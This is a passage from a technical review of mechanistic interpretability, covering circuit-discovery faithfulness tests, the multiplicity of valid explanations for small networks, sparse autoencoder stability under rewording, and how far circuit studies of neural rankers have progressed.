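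The proof assumes that the network can do the task, but in experiments this wasn't necessary. Sutter and colleagues tried to match a simple algorithm for the task with the two names to Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Using a neural network as the map, they reached 100% accuracy even on untrained models. In the largest model, linear maps came close to 100% only after full training, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

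The flexible maps failed on names absent from their training data. Anyone who uses this test on a ranker should therefore keep the map simple and check it on query words not used to fit it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives some support for linear maps. It reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing such a variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks can. But Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they may also learn part of the task.

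### Many explanations for one network

Even without flexible maps, several explanations can pass the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations of each circuit's neurons as logic gates. Starting instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to match one or the other to the network with perfect results on interchange interventions.

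The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This is mildly encouraging for rankers and language models, which use the same parts for many purposes.

The problem is probably less severe in real models than in this XOR example. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so testing on them rules out few explanations. The 85 circuits were also tested only for faithfulness, and tests for completeness and minimality would probably eliminate some. But Méloux and colleagues point out that nobody has shown why the problem should disappear in larger models. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

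*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly correct, but that their methods were too different to compare directly. Lan and colleagues propose a public platform for replications, criticism and negative results. The TAS-B example supports their proposal, since only a reproduction revealed the misplaced filler word.

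### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by building networks whose circuits they already know. Tracr, for example, compiles a short program into the parameters of a small transformer. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes what share of the preceding characters are "x". In an earlier study, none of three automated methods recovered the model's full circuit.

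This happened because the earlier study defined the correct circuit by setting connections to zero but searched for it by copying in values from another input. One disputed connection carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Setting it to zero destroys this information, while copying its value from another input changes nothing. When Miller and colleagues used copying for both steps, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly. The same happened with a second program, but both programs are very simple.

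Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, found a more serious problem. They used ten small networks with known circuits from the InterpBench collection and four tasks in pretrained language models, including the one with the two names. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size and checked whether the faithfulness score favoured the better one. In most tasks, "better" meant agreeing more often with the intact model's answers on new prompts.

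The table shows how often the worse circuit got the better score in the pretrained models. ACDC removes connections one at a time, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep.

| Method that found the circuits | Rest replaced from another prompt | Rest replaced by averages | Rest set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
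| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

When the replacement activations came from another prompt, most of these errors were small. The wrongly preferred circuits agreed with the model only one or two percentage points less often on average. Setting activations to zero could lead to much larger errors. In one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with versions that had some of its connections swapped for others. The score was higher for the worse circuit in 71.7% of these comparisons, and in those cases the worse circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often on average.

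They attribute the wrong rankings to the artificial conditions of the test. A circuit's components normally receive signals from the rest of the network, and replacing those signals may favour a worse circuit. To check this, they restored some of the original signals in 100 of the wrongly ranked pairs, and the better circuit then got the better score in 96 of them. They tried up to 50 sets of signals for each pair, which makes success easier, but the repairs also had to work on new prompts.

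Part of the disagreement may come from the measures. The main faithfulness score compares probabilities, while the check compares answers. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 52% and "John" 48%. A circuit that gives "Mary" 49% is very close in probability but changes the answer, while one that gives "Mary" 95% keeps the answer but is far off in probability. It isn't obvious which circuit explains the model better. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on answers doesn't prove that a circuit uses the model's mechanism.

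The results matter for benchmarks that rank circuit-discovery methods. MIB, introduced in 2025, has standard tasks for finding circuits and for locating variables such as the count in our toy ranker. Barez and colleagues explain that such benchmarks combine faithfulness scores across tasks. A method could therefore rank higher by finding circuits that keep working well when signals are replaced, even if those circuits don't match the model's normal behavior any more closely.

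### Formal limits on stand-in networks

The features of sparse autoencoders and transcoders describe a separate network that imitates part of the model, so they may not describe the model itself. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) compared the 20 most active features before and after rewording a sentence, in five model families including GPT-2, Gemma and Llama.

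For sparse autoencoders on GPT-2, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the average overlap to 0.37, or about 11 shared features out of 20. Having a language model rewrite the sentence reduced it to 0.13, or about five shared features. GPT-2's transcoders were more stable, with overlaps of 0.79 and 0.54.

Ladner and Althoff also used formal verification, which gives a guarantee for a whole range of inputs instead of a sample. For an autoencoder at layer 6 of GPT-2, only two or three of the top 20 features could be proven to survive rewording, even after they retrained the autoencoder to imitate the model more closely. More features may survive in practice, because the guarantee also has to cover points between real activations, which no sentence may produce.

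These changes are partly due to the model itself. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word replacements, so we should expect some of its features to change too. The results also don't apply directly to circuits of attention heads, such as the one researchers found in the MiniLM ranker itself. They do suggest a risk in auditing a dense retriever from feature names alone, because a rewording that leaves the ranking unchanged could still change the list of names.

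### Is a complete explanation the right goal?

According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour. Whether that is enough depends on the goal of mechanistic interpretability. They distinguish an ambitious approach, which aims for complete understanding, from a pragmatic one, which focuses on interventions for particular safety tasks.

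Méloux and colleagues discuss two reasons to doubt that a network can be completely understood. Some questions about its circuits are computationally intractable, and the evidence may always fit more than one explanation. Physicists accept a similar ambiguity in classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. On the pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict the model's behaviour or help someone control it.

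In 2023, Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention based on distributed alignment search can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that the resulting explanation misrepresents the mechanism. Wu and colleagues replied that the explanation still predicts and controls the behaviour. Both points can be correct. An engineer who wants to stop a ranker from favouring a brand may need only a reliable way to change its scores, but a dormant pathway could mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the ranker normally favours that brand.

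More complete explanations are most useful when someone needs to rule something out. A partial circuit can show that a ranker uses exact matches, but not that it ignores brand names, because the part that responds to brand names may lie outside the circuit. Lan and colleagues make a related point about medicine and autonomous systems, where people need to know which claims they can trust before relying on them. Partial explanations seem sufficient for many uses, as long as researchers test them for each use.

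### How far ranker studies have got

Most ranker studies have tested whether particular components are necessary. Fewer have tested whether those components are enough.

| Study and model | Works alone | Complete | No idle parts | Predicts new results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, MiniLM cross-encoder | Circuit not run alone; a formula built from its signals had a correlation of 0.816 with the scores | Not tested | 13 matching heads removed only as a group | Passed: IDF edits moved scores in the predicted direction |
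| Reusch and Belinkov, generative retrieval | 78 to 94% as many successful queries as the full model | Not tested | Tested in groups | Not tried |
| Vast and colleagues, three cross-encoders | Nearly full ranking quality with 9 to 21% of attention directions | Not tested | Training discouraged extra directions | Passed in part: the masks also worked in new domains |
| Liu and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Not tried | Not tested | Heads removed in groups of 20 or more | Not tried |
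| Chen and colleagues, TAS-B | Not tried | Not tested | Not tested for each head | Failed: the heads did not raise the score when the added word came first |

Reusch and Belinkov's experiment with a reduced model comes closest to the faithfulness test that Wang and colleagues used. Vast and colleagues' result is weaker evidence for a circuit because they left the feed-forward layers intact and trained the masks to preserve the scores.

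The MiniLM circuit is the most detailed of these explanations, but its central test has not yet been run. Lu and colleagues identified 19 heads. A researcher could keep those heads and the feed-forward layers, replace the outputs of the other 125 heads with their averages, and measure how well the model still ranks documents. Removing the same matching heads from both this reduced model and the full one would show whether MiniLM has backup heads, as GPT-2 does.

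None of these studies tested a complete algorithm with interchange interventions. For MiniLM, a researcher could copy the soft term frequency from one query-document pair into another and check whether the score changes by the amount the BM25-like formula predicts. This would test the order of the steps as well as the components, because the circuit is supposed to find matches first and weight them by rarity later.

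The heads that Liu and colleagues found in Llama still need a specificity test. Barez and colleagues define specificity as an intervention's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on the target and control behaviours. Removing the 80 heads lowered F1 for judging relevance by 0.44. If it also lowered F1 on unrelated yes-or-no questions by 0.40, specificity would be 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.40), or 0.52. If it had no effect on the unrelated questions, specificity would be 1.
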